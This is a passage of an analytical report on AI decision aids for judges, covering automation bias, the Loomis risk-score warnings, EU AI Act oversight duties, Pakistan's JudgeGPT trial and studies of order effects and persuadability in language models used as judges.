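These results don't carry over directly to a decision-support tool. Judges know that a prosecutor wants to win, and they hear the defence argue the opposite, whereas a score looks neutral and may go unopposed. As Shroff and Vamvourellis point out, it is also unclear whether agreeing with the prosecutor is the easy option for these judges, who released over 40 percent of the defendants for whom prosecutors had requested bail.

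### A test of whether a tool offsets fatigue

Researchers could settle whether the tool offsets fatigue by randomly showing judges a recommendation in some cases but not others, and recording the time since each judge's last break. If it does, favourable rulings should decline less steeply over a session in the cases where judges saw a recommendation.

None of the court studies described here makes this comparison, so they provide no direct evidence that a risk score protects defendants from a tired judge, even if tiredness does affect rulings. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that little is known about how judges' responses to AI advice vary across people and circumstances, and they call this a substantial gap in the research.

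The test would need to record the content of each recommendation as well as the time. In the next example, a judge would give a defendant 30 months early in a session and 34 months late in it. Her weight on the tool is 0.3 when she is fresh, and in the last four rows it rises to 0.5 when she is tired:

| Situation | Early sentence | Late sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 30 | 34 | +4 |
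| Recommends 30, weight stays at 0.3 | 30 | 32.8 | +2.8 |
| Recommends 30, weight rises | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| Recommends 50, weight rises | 36 | 42 | +6 |
| Recommends 20, weight rises | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Recommends 10, weight rises | 24 | 22 | −2 |

A recommendation of 20 months makes the time of day appear irrelevant, although the judge is just as tired and relies on the tool more. A recommendation of 50 months leaves the late defendant worse off, relative to the early one, than he would be with no tool. If a court's recommendations were a mix of high and low, these effects could cancel out, and a study that looked only at the average would report that the tool had flattened the decline. Researchers would have to analyse high and low recommendations separately to find out whether the judge had become more consistent or just more dependent on the tool.

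The test would also need a very large sample. A tool that removed 30 percent of the 6-point pre-lunch decline that Shroff and Vamvourellis found would reduce it by 1.8 points. Even if every hearing took place at the very start or very end of a session, a study would need more than 90,000 hearings, about as many as in their whole dataset, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. The Dane County trial randomised the printout, but its published analyses cover 1,891 cases, which is far too few. On the same assumption about timing, the margin of error would be about eight points, more than the entire decline.

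New Jersey might allow a rougher comparison. *Tired Judges?* used hearings from before the state's bail reform, and *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (2021) used 372 hearings from two courts after the reform, when judges had risk-based recommendations. If both sets of records include the order of cases, researchers could check whether rulings changed less over a session once judges had the recommendations. But the reform changed much besides the information judges received, and a few hundred hearings would reveal only a very large effect.

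Medical research offers more on whether tired people rely more on advice. For example, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that people may miss a decision aid's mistakes near the end of a shift. But missing those mistakes doesn't show whether the aid makes decisions more consistent overall.

Medicine would be a better setting than a courtroom for testing whether a shared recommendation makes decisions more consistent. A hospital could give radiologists images with a known diagnosis at different points in a shift, show the aid's suggestion for a random half of them, and make some of the suggestions wrong. It could then measure whether the readings became more consistent and whether they became more accurate. A court can measure only consistency with any confidence, because it will never know what the people it detained would have done if released. If a judge follows a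 mistaken recommendation for cash bail both when she is rested and when she is tired, her rulings will look consistent even though defendants who would have stayed out of trouble are in jail.

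## Ways of presenting a score that protect independent judgement

A court that uses risk scores can try to keep judges from following incorrect scores by changing how it presents them. It can show the score later, attach a warning, make the judge think before accepting it, or change the wording. Researchers have tested several of these measures, nearly always on laypeople.

### Asking for a judgement first

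With most tools, the official sees the score before forming a view. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, shows its assessment with buttons to confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. They would often have reached the same answer anyway, but nobody can tell how often, because they never record their own view before seeing the tool's.

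A score can't influence which facts a judge notices in the file if she decides before seeing it. Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of this order with 150 people from Spain, who read witness testimony about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Participants also saw invented ratings, presented as an AI system's, that fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants gave their own rating before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own.

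| Participants whose own rating was correct | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI right (both of two cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The lower row counts only people who got both cases right. If people's two answers were independent, accuracy per case was about 59 percent for those who judged first and 79 percent for those who saw the AI's rating first. A correct rating therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 29. On these figures, showing the rating first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 60 percent of the time. This AI was right in two cases out of three, so the people who saw its rating first did slightly better overall.

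The participants who judged first could change their answer after seeing the AI's rating. In the third case, 49 of the 74 were right on their own, but only 32 were right after seeing the AI's wrong rating. That is 43 percent, compared with 34 percent of the other participants at the same stage, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 accepted the AI's rating. The other 32 chose "medium", which was also wrong, but a court that counted overrides would have taken their answers as a sign of healthy scepticism.

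A second experiment used 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100 for the probability of guilt. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and people who had seen the wrong rating gave 28. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71 respectively. Correct ratings moved people by only 2 to 4 points, and neither of those differences was statistically significant on its own.

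Agudo and colleagues' data don't quite support their inference that correct AI support is less useful than it seems. A test that combined the innocent and guilty cases found a small helpful effect (p = 0.022). The researchers had also removed all the ambiguous testimony, so participants hardly needed help, and good advice could do much more in a borderline case. As before, judging first did not improve the answers people gave when shown a wrong rating. About 30 percent of each group got all three of those cases right.

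Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that a first estimate can even increase reliance on a tool. They asked 531 people on Mechanical Turk how likely various Pennsylvania offenders were to be rearrested within three years. For 25 of the offenders, some participants saw a tool's estimate straight away, while others gave their own estimate, saw the tool's, and could then revise. The first estimates were 18.8 percentage points from the tool's on average, and the revised ones 13.3. People who saw the tool's estimate straight away ended up 16.1 points from it, so committing to an answer left people closer to the tool. Accuracy was about 57 percent either way. (In another experiment, which both teams cite, Green and Chen got the most accurate predictions from people who answered first.)

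Fogliato and colleagues conclude that participants did not anchor on the tool, but they mean only that its estimate had no more influence when participants saw it earlier. The estimate influenced people in both groups. The median assessment also took ten seconds, so the first answer may not have involved much thought. Someone who sees a statistical estimate next to her own quick guess, and is invited to revise the guess, may well feel that she ought to move it towards the estimate.

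Recording a first judgement therefore doesn't reliably protect the final ruling, but it does show what the judge thought on her own. With both decisions on file, a court can measure how far each judge moves towards the scores and look into any score that surprised her. Agudo and colleagues go further and propose using the AI only for a second opinion after the human decision, with another person settling disagreements. Nobody has tried this in a court, and it would need a lot of staff. In Dane County, for example, the judge's unaided decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases.

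Writing down an answer could also make people stick to it when it is wrong. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues answered first and usually kept their answers when the more accurate program gave a different one. Agudo and colleagues suspect that answering first contributed to this. Fogliato's participants were more willing to change their answers, but they had nothing to lose by changing an anonymous guess. A judge whose first view is in the court file may have to explain to an appeal court why a computer changed her mind, so it might be better to keep that record private.

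### The Loomis warning

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required a written warning. The trial judge had mentioned Loomis's high scores when ruling out probation, and Loomis argued that any use of them violated his right to due process. The court disagreed, but it held that a score must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe (California Courts, 2024). The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

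Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list these limits and give five cautions:

- COMPAS is proprietary, and this has kept its weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
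- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted these cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. They do this poorly, because a judge can't tell from them whether a particular score is too high or too low, or by how much. The duty to give independent reasons is more demanding, but if a high score brings the worst facts in the file to mind, a judge can easily find reasons for a harsh sentence.

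Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added in a concurring opinion that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply when judges can't observe how much a score has influenced them. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. That may be true, but most of the junior lawyers in the dice experiment also thought the number they rolled had no bearing on their sentences.

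*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying which defendants went on to reoffend. Plainer language made no real difference, even with a statement that machine predictions are not very accurate.

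Only a much stronger package, which combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, clearly reduced how much participants followed the advice. Unfortunately, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. A general warning gives people a reason to distrust scores but no way to tell which ones are wrong, so it can always lead them to discount accurate ones. Judges might respond differently, since they have more practice with such cases and a supreme court's instructions bind them, but nobody seems to have tested the warning on them.

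### Friction and explanations

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think a problem through before they can accept an automated answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested one that, again, asked people to answer first. As Agudo and colleagues describe the experiment, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish so that they could swap the dish for a similar one with less. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less than people who saw the suggestion first. The suggestion still had some influence on them, and choosing a meal is a very different task from setting bail.

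Explaining the score may not protect a judge's independent judgement. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more accepting. This makes sense if the explanation gives only reasons for the score. A judge who is told that a defendant got a 5 because of two missed hearings and a pending charge has not heard any reasons to doubt that score.

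Holding people accountable has worked better. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and her co-authors in which people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Courts would struggle to do the same because of the selective labels problem.

Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss two measures that they have not tested. "Reflection machines" are programs that ask the user questions about a recommendation, such as what else could explain the facts. "Defeaters" are counter-arguments displayed alongside the system's advice. For the defendant who was mistakenly scored 5 because a clerk entered his missed hearing twice, a reflection machine might ask the judge which facts would persuade her to release him. A defeater might be that the two missed hearings on his record have the same date, or that he has attended every hearing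 since.

To counter automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues prefer presenting evidence against the recommendation to questioning the data behind it. Questioning the data looks more promising for courts, because software can detect a problem such as a duplicate entry and would alert the judge only in files that contain one. A system that produced a counter-argument to every recommendation would also cast doubt on sound ones.

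They acknowledge that judges or other users could start clicking through the prompts as a formality, and that too many counter-arguments could overwhelm them. Both measures also take time, which is a serious problem in a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

Existing systems often require extra work from people who disagree with them. A second person must validate any change an official makes to a RisCanvi assessment. Judges in Pennsylvania must justify in writing any departure from the sentencing guidelines. Such rules probably make decisions more consistent, but they also make agreeing easier than disagreeing, which is the opposite of what cognitive forcing is meant to do.

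### Probabilities, categories and recommendations

Risk categories are easy to read, but officials can easily misinterpret them. Only about 18 percent of the inmates whom RisCanvi rated as high risk reoffended. An official who sees "high risk" may assume a much higher rate, and Agudo and colleagues report that officials cannot see the actual figure when they use the system.

A probability is clearer, but it can mislead unless the tool is well calibrated, and few validation studies test calibration. A judge must also decide whether a probability such as 40 percent is high, and people differ in what they do with such a number. When Fogliato's participants put the chance of rearrest below 50 percent, they still predicted a rearrest about a quarter of the time.

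Advice seems to influence people more when it takes the same form as the decision they have to make. Fogliato and colleagues showed participants the tool's probability but not its yes-or-no prediction. Seeing the probability reduced the share of cases in which participants' own yes-or-no answers conflicted with the tool's from 38 to 35 percent, a drop of about a tenth. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants saw a yes-or-no prediction, and disagreements fell by about a fifth. Fogliato and colleagues think the format probably explains the difference, though the experiments also used different cases and tools.

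A recommended outcome may influence judges even more. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action rather than just supporting the user's analysis. The jumps in sentences at Virginia's cut-offs are consistent with this.

Leaving out the recommendation also leaves judges room to weigh factors other than risk. In Fogliato's Pennsylvania data, courts incarcerated 68 percent of people charged with drug felonies and 21 percent of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although their rearrest rates were almost identical (47 and 45 percent). Judges were evidently responding to the seriousness of the offence, which a recommendation based only on risk would not reflect.

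But without a recommendation, each judge has to choose her own cut-off. Suppose one judge detains anyone with a risk of at least 30 percent and another uses a cut-off of 50 percent. The first would detain a defendant with a 40 percent risk and the second would release him, even though both judges accept the score.

### What it costs to weaken a score

Most of these measures would reduce the influence of right and wrong scores alike. Take the earlier example of a court with 10 months of noise, where judges give a recommendation a weight of 0.3, and suppose a new warning halves that weight. The table shows the mean squared error, which would be 100 without the tool:

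| Recommendation | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 72 |
| 20 months too long | 85 | 81 |
| 30 months too long | 130 | 93 |

The warning helps a lot when the recommendation is 30 months too long, hardly helps when it is 20 months too long, and does considerable harm when the recommendation is correct. It also raises the noise from 7 months to 8.5 in every row, so a court that adopted the tool to make sentences more alike would lose half the gain.

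A measure can avoid this trade-off only if it reduces the influence of wrong scores more than that of right ones. An alert about duplicate entries would do that, but the graphical warnings in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment reduced the influence of right scores more. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) propose a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person deciding. This would preserve useful advice if the system could predict well enough when a judge needs it. But the judge might come to treat the absence of advice as approval, which makes errors of omission more likely. Two judges with the same case might also receive different help, so their rulings could diverge.

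### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable this awareness falls on providers.

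Awareness is a modest goal. The Loomis cautions were also meant to make judges aware of a tool's limits, but they did not change bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. Article 14 sets no rule on whether a judge should form her own view before seeing the output.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help courts research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The list does not cover purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. A simple points table might fall outside the Act altogether, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A table whose points come from a regression is a borderline case.

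The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. The new date for the court systems on the list is 2 December 2027.

Courts that use a high-risk system must have people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. Judges already review each output, but Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers their responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases and concludes that overseeing the system is too big a job for them alone.

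The research on errors supports Banks. A judge can override a score that looks wrong, but she can't tell from her own cases whether the tool scores a whole group of defendants too high. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues for dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. Such a body could compare scores with outcomes across many courts, but it would have to stay out of individual rulings to avoid becoming a new threat to judges' independence.

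Somebody also has to check whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for human oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button and that the judges attended a course. Testing whether judges catch mistakes would require mock cases with known errors in the scores, like the ones Agudo and colleagues gave to laypeople. The test would also need plenty of accurate scores, because a judge who rejected every score would catch all the errors.

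## Generative AI assistants for judges

A generative AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. A judge can ask it to summarise a file, explain a statute, find precedents or draft a ruling. Its answer can affect the result of a case even if it contains no number or recommended outcome. Testing whether a judge notices a wrong score is fairly simple, because the score is one number and the tester knows what it should be. Testing whether a judge notices errors in an assistant's answer is harder.

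Suppose a defendant sent a threatening message and also has a steady job. An assistant's summary might open with the message and mention the job in the last line, or do the reverse. Both versions would be accurate, but a judge who had no time to read the full file could form a different impression from each. The court would have no override to record, because the assistant made no recommendation.

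An assistant is also less predictable than a points table. A language model's answer depends on how the judge words the question, and most systems add some randomness, so even the same question can get different answers. An assistant is attractive mainly because it can read things a score leaves out, such as witness statements and lawyers' arguments, but this also lets lawyers influence its answers.

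### How many judges use AI

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, 62 percent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research (30 percent), followed by document review (16 percent). Only 1.8 percent, or about two judges, used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. The same share used it to make decisions, and 4.5 percent used it to inform decisions.

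The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 30 percent who used AI for research, since judges presumably consider that research when they rule. They may not think of a list of precedents as influencing a decision.

Some judges were also unsure what their staff did. About 40 percent said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and a quarter had no official policy on AI. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question; ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

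Nearly four in five of the sampled judges did not reply, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore provides a rough estimate of how common AI is in federal courts, and is even less reliable for uses that judges might be reluctant to admit.

Some governments are now officially introducing AI assistants for judges. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports that in June 2026 the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, announced that AI legal assistants would help Crown Court judges, who hear serious criminal cases in England and Wales. Pakistan had already given an AI assistant to more than a thousand trial judges in an experiment.

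### The JudgeGPT trial

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a chatbot called JudgeGPT with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. They built it with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and has access to 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the software searches these documents by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages, each about two pages long. The answer cites the passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check.

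The precedents that a keyword search returns depend on the judge's wording. A judge who asks for cases in which courts refused bail to smugglers will probably get different precedents from one who asks for cases in which courts granted it.

The trial had three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
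| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges how to write prompts, which tasks suit a language model, and how to check for invented citations. The generic course covered subjects such as machine learning and online legal research, but did not cover JudgeGPT.

Judges with targeted training used the tool far more than those with generic training. Forty weeks after getting access, the targeted group had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while the generic group had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Homework explains some of the difference, because the targeted course had five assignments that required using AI. But it can't explain all of it, because the gap kept growing long after the lectures ended.

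The groups in the table are not fully comparable. *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the trial's analysis plan, shows that the judges joined in two waves. In February 2024, the researchers randomly assigned the first 979 volunteers either to get JudgeGPT and targeted training immediately or to wait until September. Another 580 judges signed up later, and only they could be assigned to any of the three groups. The control group therefore consists entirely of late volunteers, while most of the targeted-training group volunteered early. Early volunteers reported heavier workloads and more confidence in their legal research, so they may have responded differently to the tool.

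In the survey, targeted training raised the overall share of judges who said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week by 13 percentage points. But among the late volunteers, the estimated rise was 8 points with targeted training and 7 with generic training, and neither was statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise, but they give little support to the claim that targeted training matters more than generic training. The login records are better evidence for that claim, though Mehmood and colleagues don't report them separately for late volunteers.

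Even without JudgeGPT, 55 percent of the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots. The trial therefore compares the tool with whatever judges would otherwise have used, which could make JudgeGPT's benefits look smaller than they are.

### What judges asked

Because JudgeGPT ran on the researchers' own platform, they could see what judges typed. They sorted the conversations of 805 judges by task:

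| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving text the judge supplied | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes and precedents | 12% |
| Deciding how to rule in a specific case | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |
| Translation, critique and other uses | 5% |

The 8 percent is the most worrying figure. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. For the median judge, such requests made up less than 1 percent of conversations, so a minority of judges made most of them.

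Mehmood and colleagues also classified the conversations by how much of the work the judge handed over. In 18 percent, on average, the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. The median judge did this in about one conversation in eight, so the practice was not limited to a few enthusiasts. The researchers conclude that judges do not appear to use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker, which is a reasonable description of most conversations but not of those in which the judge handed over this much.

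Targeted training led judges to use AI assistants more to improve and summarise text and less for general legal questions, where an invented answer is more likely and harder to check. The course had recommended this change. The assignments may have contributed, but the shift suggests that judges will change how they use an assistant if someone explains its weaknesses.

### Why the caseload estimate depends on districts

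The trial's main result is that courts with JudgeGPT resolved more cases. Pakistan's official statistics report resolved cases only by district, so the researchers couldn't compare individual judges with and without the tool. Instead, they calculated the share of judges in each of 118 districts who were assigned to JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then checked whether resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where that share was higher.

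By this method, going from no exposure to full exposure would add 9,239 resolved cases a year. The median district's exposure was about 20 percent, which would add about 1,848 cases (0.20 × 9,239), or 6.3 percent of the 29,200 cases the average district resolves in a year.

Only a fifth of the judges in such a district were in the March group, so if the whole 6.3 percent increase came from them, each must have resolved about 32 percent more cases. Because they did not report longer hours, they would have needed to cut the average time per case by roughly a quarter. That would be a large effect for a tool they opened about one and a half times a week.

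Exposure is also only partly random. Consider two hypothetical districts with 20 judges each. In the first, 12 judges volunteer and 6 win early access, for an exposure of 30 percent. In the second, 4 volunteer and 2 win, for an exposure of 10 percent. Half the volunteers won in each district, so the difference in exposure comes entirely from how many judges volunteered. A district with many volunteers might have an energetic chief judge who was also clearing the backlog in other ways. Mehmood and colleagues remove lasting differences between districts and adjust for the number of judges and vacancies. They also find that exposure was unrelated to several district characteristics before the trial. But they do not adjust for the number of volunteers, an adjustment that would have isolated the random part of exposure.

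The second group of judges, who had to wait, got JudgeGPT in September 2024, so they could have contributed to that year's figures without counting towards exposure. Districts with many judges in the first group probably also had many in the second. If so, the estimate of the first group's effect includes some of the second group's.

An effect of this size is also hard to detect in such volatile data. The number of cases closed across Pakistan fell by more than half in 2022, almost doubled in 2023 and rose by another 50 percent in 2024.

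Finally, the paper's summary statistics list an average exposure of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, which is impossible for a share that should never exceed 1. The mistake may be in the table alone, but if the same values went into the main analysis, its estimate would imply more than 440,000 extra cases in one district, about 15 times what the average district resolves in a year. The estimate remained positive when the researchers left out any one region, which is somewhat reassuring. Until they explain the discrepancy, the 6.3 percent figure is best treated as provisional, and so is their estimate that JudgeGPT saves the courts $38.50 for every dollar spent.

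### Appeals and the quality of judgments

Courts could resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. The appeal rate fell by less than 1 percent at median exposure, from an average of about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. This fall is uncertain because it was not statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. The figures cover only appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to learn whether higher courts overturn more of the judgments. The figures also share the weaknesses of the exposure measure.

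The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that participants submitted as part of their courses. A language model compared judgments written by the same judge before and after the training, without being told which came first. It rated the later one higher in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group. The difference is only weakly significant, and it is not significant under a test better suited to this small sample of 259 judges.

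A language model might also favour prose written by a language model. To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, and their pooled ratings agreed with the model's 71 percent of the time. The model's ratings are therefore about as good as a second lawyer's, but lawyers often disagree about which judgment is better.

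Targeted training with JudgeGPT had no clear effect on the length or readability of judgments, or on biased language about women or religion. According to the paper's ethics appendix, access without training may lower the quality of judgments, but the paper's estimate for judges with generic training suggests higher quality, though it is very imprecise.

None of these outcomes measures consistency between judges, deference to the tool or fatigue. A judge who resolves more cases and writes good judgments may be ruling more like her colleagues or less like them. She may also be accepting wrong answers from the tool that nobody appeals.

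The platform's records include login times, so researchers could check whether judges delegate more late in the day. When a judge asked JudgeGPT how to rule, researchers could also compare its answer with the actual ruling, if they could obtain it, although a match alone would not prove that the judge deferred to the tool. Measuring consistency would require a separate test, such as giving the same mock case file to many judges with and without the tool.

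### Whether the models are consistent

An assistant is unlikely to make judges more consistent if its own answers vary. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study presents this closeness as a sign that models can be more accurate when properly prompted.

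The first result is believable, but the second does not show accuracy. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs by only 2, so it beats the judges on this measure. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges by an average of 2.8. The study acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown and calls the judges' average a conservative benchmark. However, closeness to that average measures how typical a sentence is, and a model can give typical sentences while repeating the judges' shared mistakes.

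Unsurprisingly, a model varies less than a group of people. Running one model many times is like asking a single judge the same question repeatedly, which measures only occasion noise. In a group of 123 judges, the members also differ from one another in severity and in how they react to particular crimes.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence, which should make no difference to a verdict, affects GPT models' judgments of guilt. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, each gave 720 ratings of the probability of guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. In roughly half the trials, the model also gave an interim rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski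 and colleagues, in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, rated the same cases.

| Average final rating | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
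| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to whatever came last. The effect was about as strong in GPT-4o as in people, and much weaker in GPT-5.2. GPT-4o also rated defendants as guiltier when it had to give an interim rating, regardless of the order.

Despite this, the models were more consistent than the people. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, ratings of the same case typically varied by 2.5 points among people, 1 point for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-5.2. The order of evidence therefore adds little noise to GPT-5.2's ratings, but it could still cause unfairness. If prosecutors always speak last and the assistant always reads the file in that order, every defendant is worse off by the same small amount, which no measure of spread would detect.

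An assistant that summarizes a case has to put the facts in some order, and people's ratings moved by almost a point when only the order changed. This suggests that an assistant could influence a verdict just by what it mentions last, although the participants included laypeople, so the effect on judges alone may be different.

Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced the order effect but did not remove it. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled the effect. Asking either model to act as a legal expert did not reliably reduce it.

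The models had to answer with only a number, so the experiment does not show how they would perform if they could first write out an analysis, as a court's assistant normally would. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to order. However, JudgeGPT used the GPT-4 family, which includes the more sensitive of the two models, and a court that buys an assistant may keep it for years after researchers have turned to newer models.

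### When the better advocate wins

A risk score does not depend on how well anyone argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models that act as judges. The study used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so there was no agreed right answer. Stronger and weaker AI models wrote arguments for each side, and other models ruled after reading the facts and the competing arguments.

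Legal Futures reports that all 20 systems tested, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were open to persuasion. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, and 90 percent of the time in the most extreme contests.

If each side has the stronger advocate equally often, a judge who ignores the quality of advocacy will rule for the stronger advocate half the time. Suppose the quality of advocacy determines the outcome in some share of cases and makes no difference in the rest. If the stronger advocate wins 58 percent of all cases, that share is 16 percent, because the stronger advocate wins all of those cases and half of the other 84 percent. If the stronger advocate wins 71 percent, the share is 42 percent.

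It is hard to say whether this is too much. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who can never be persuaded is a bad judge, since hearings would have no purpose. The cases had also divided experienced appeal judges, so arguments would probably matter more than usual. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same measure for human judges, who also hear lawyers of varying skill.

The result still matters for courts that use assistants only for support. If a judge asks for a neutral summary of two briefs, the summary may make the better-written one look stronger than it deserves. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing research and case analysis shapes people's decisions even if it makes none itself. A better lawyer can already sway the judge in court, so an assistant with the same weakness would give that side a second advantage, with the greatest risk to people without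 a lawyer.

### What a draft ruling might do

A draft ruling could influence a judge more than a summary does. A proposed sentence of 30 months, for example, is an ordinary anchor in the same unit as the judge's decision. The draft also includes selected facts and reasons for the ruling. If anchors work by bringing supporting facts to mind, a draft does this directly by stating them.

AI drafts would also weaken the safeguard in *Loomis*, which requires a judge who uses a COMPAS score to give independent reasons for the sentence. Writing those reasons forces the judge to think about the case, but an assistant can produce a page of plausible reasons for either outcome in seconds.

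The Pakistan trial offers a little evidence that judges keep AI-generated text in their judgments. Detection software classified about 15 percent of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated. The estimate for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training was 8.5 percentage points higher, but this increase is statistically uncertain. A judge who keeps an assistant's wording has also not necessarily adopted its conclusion, since the judge may have decided the case before asking for help with the prose.

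Drafting tools could make some rulings fairer. In the Israeli parole hearings, favourable decisions took more time and writing than refusals. If some judges refuse partly because it is less work, a tool that drafts both kinds of decision equally quickly would remove that incentive. This is speculative, because the parole study could not establish why the judges refused.

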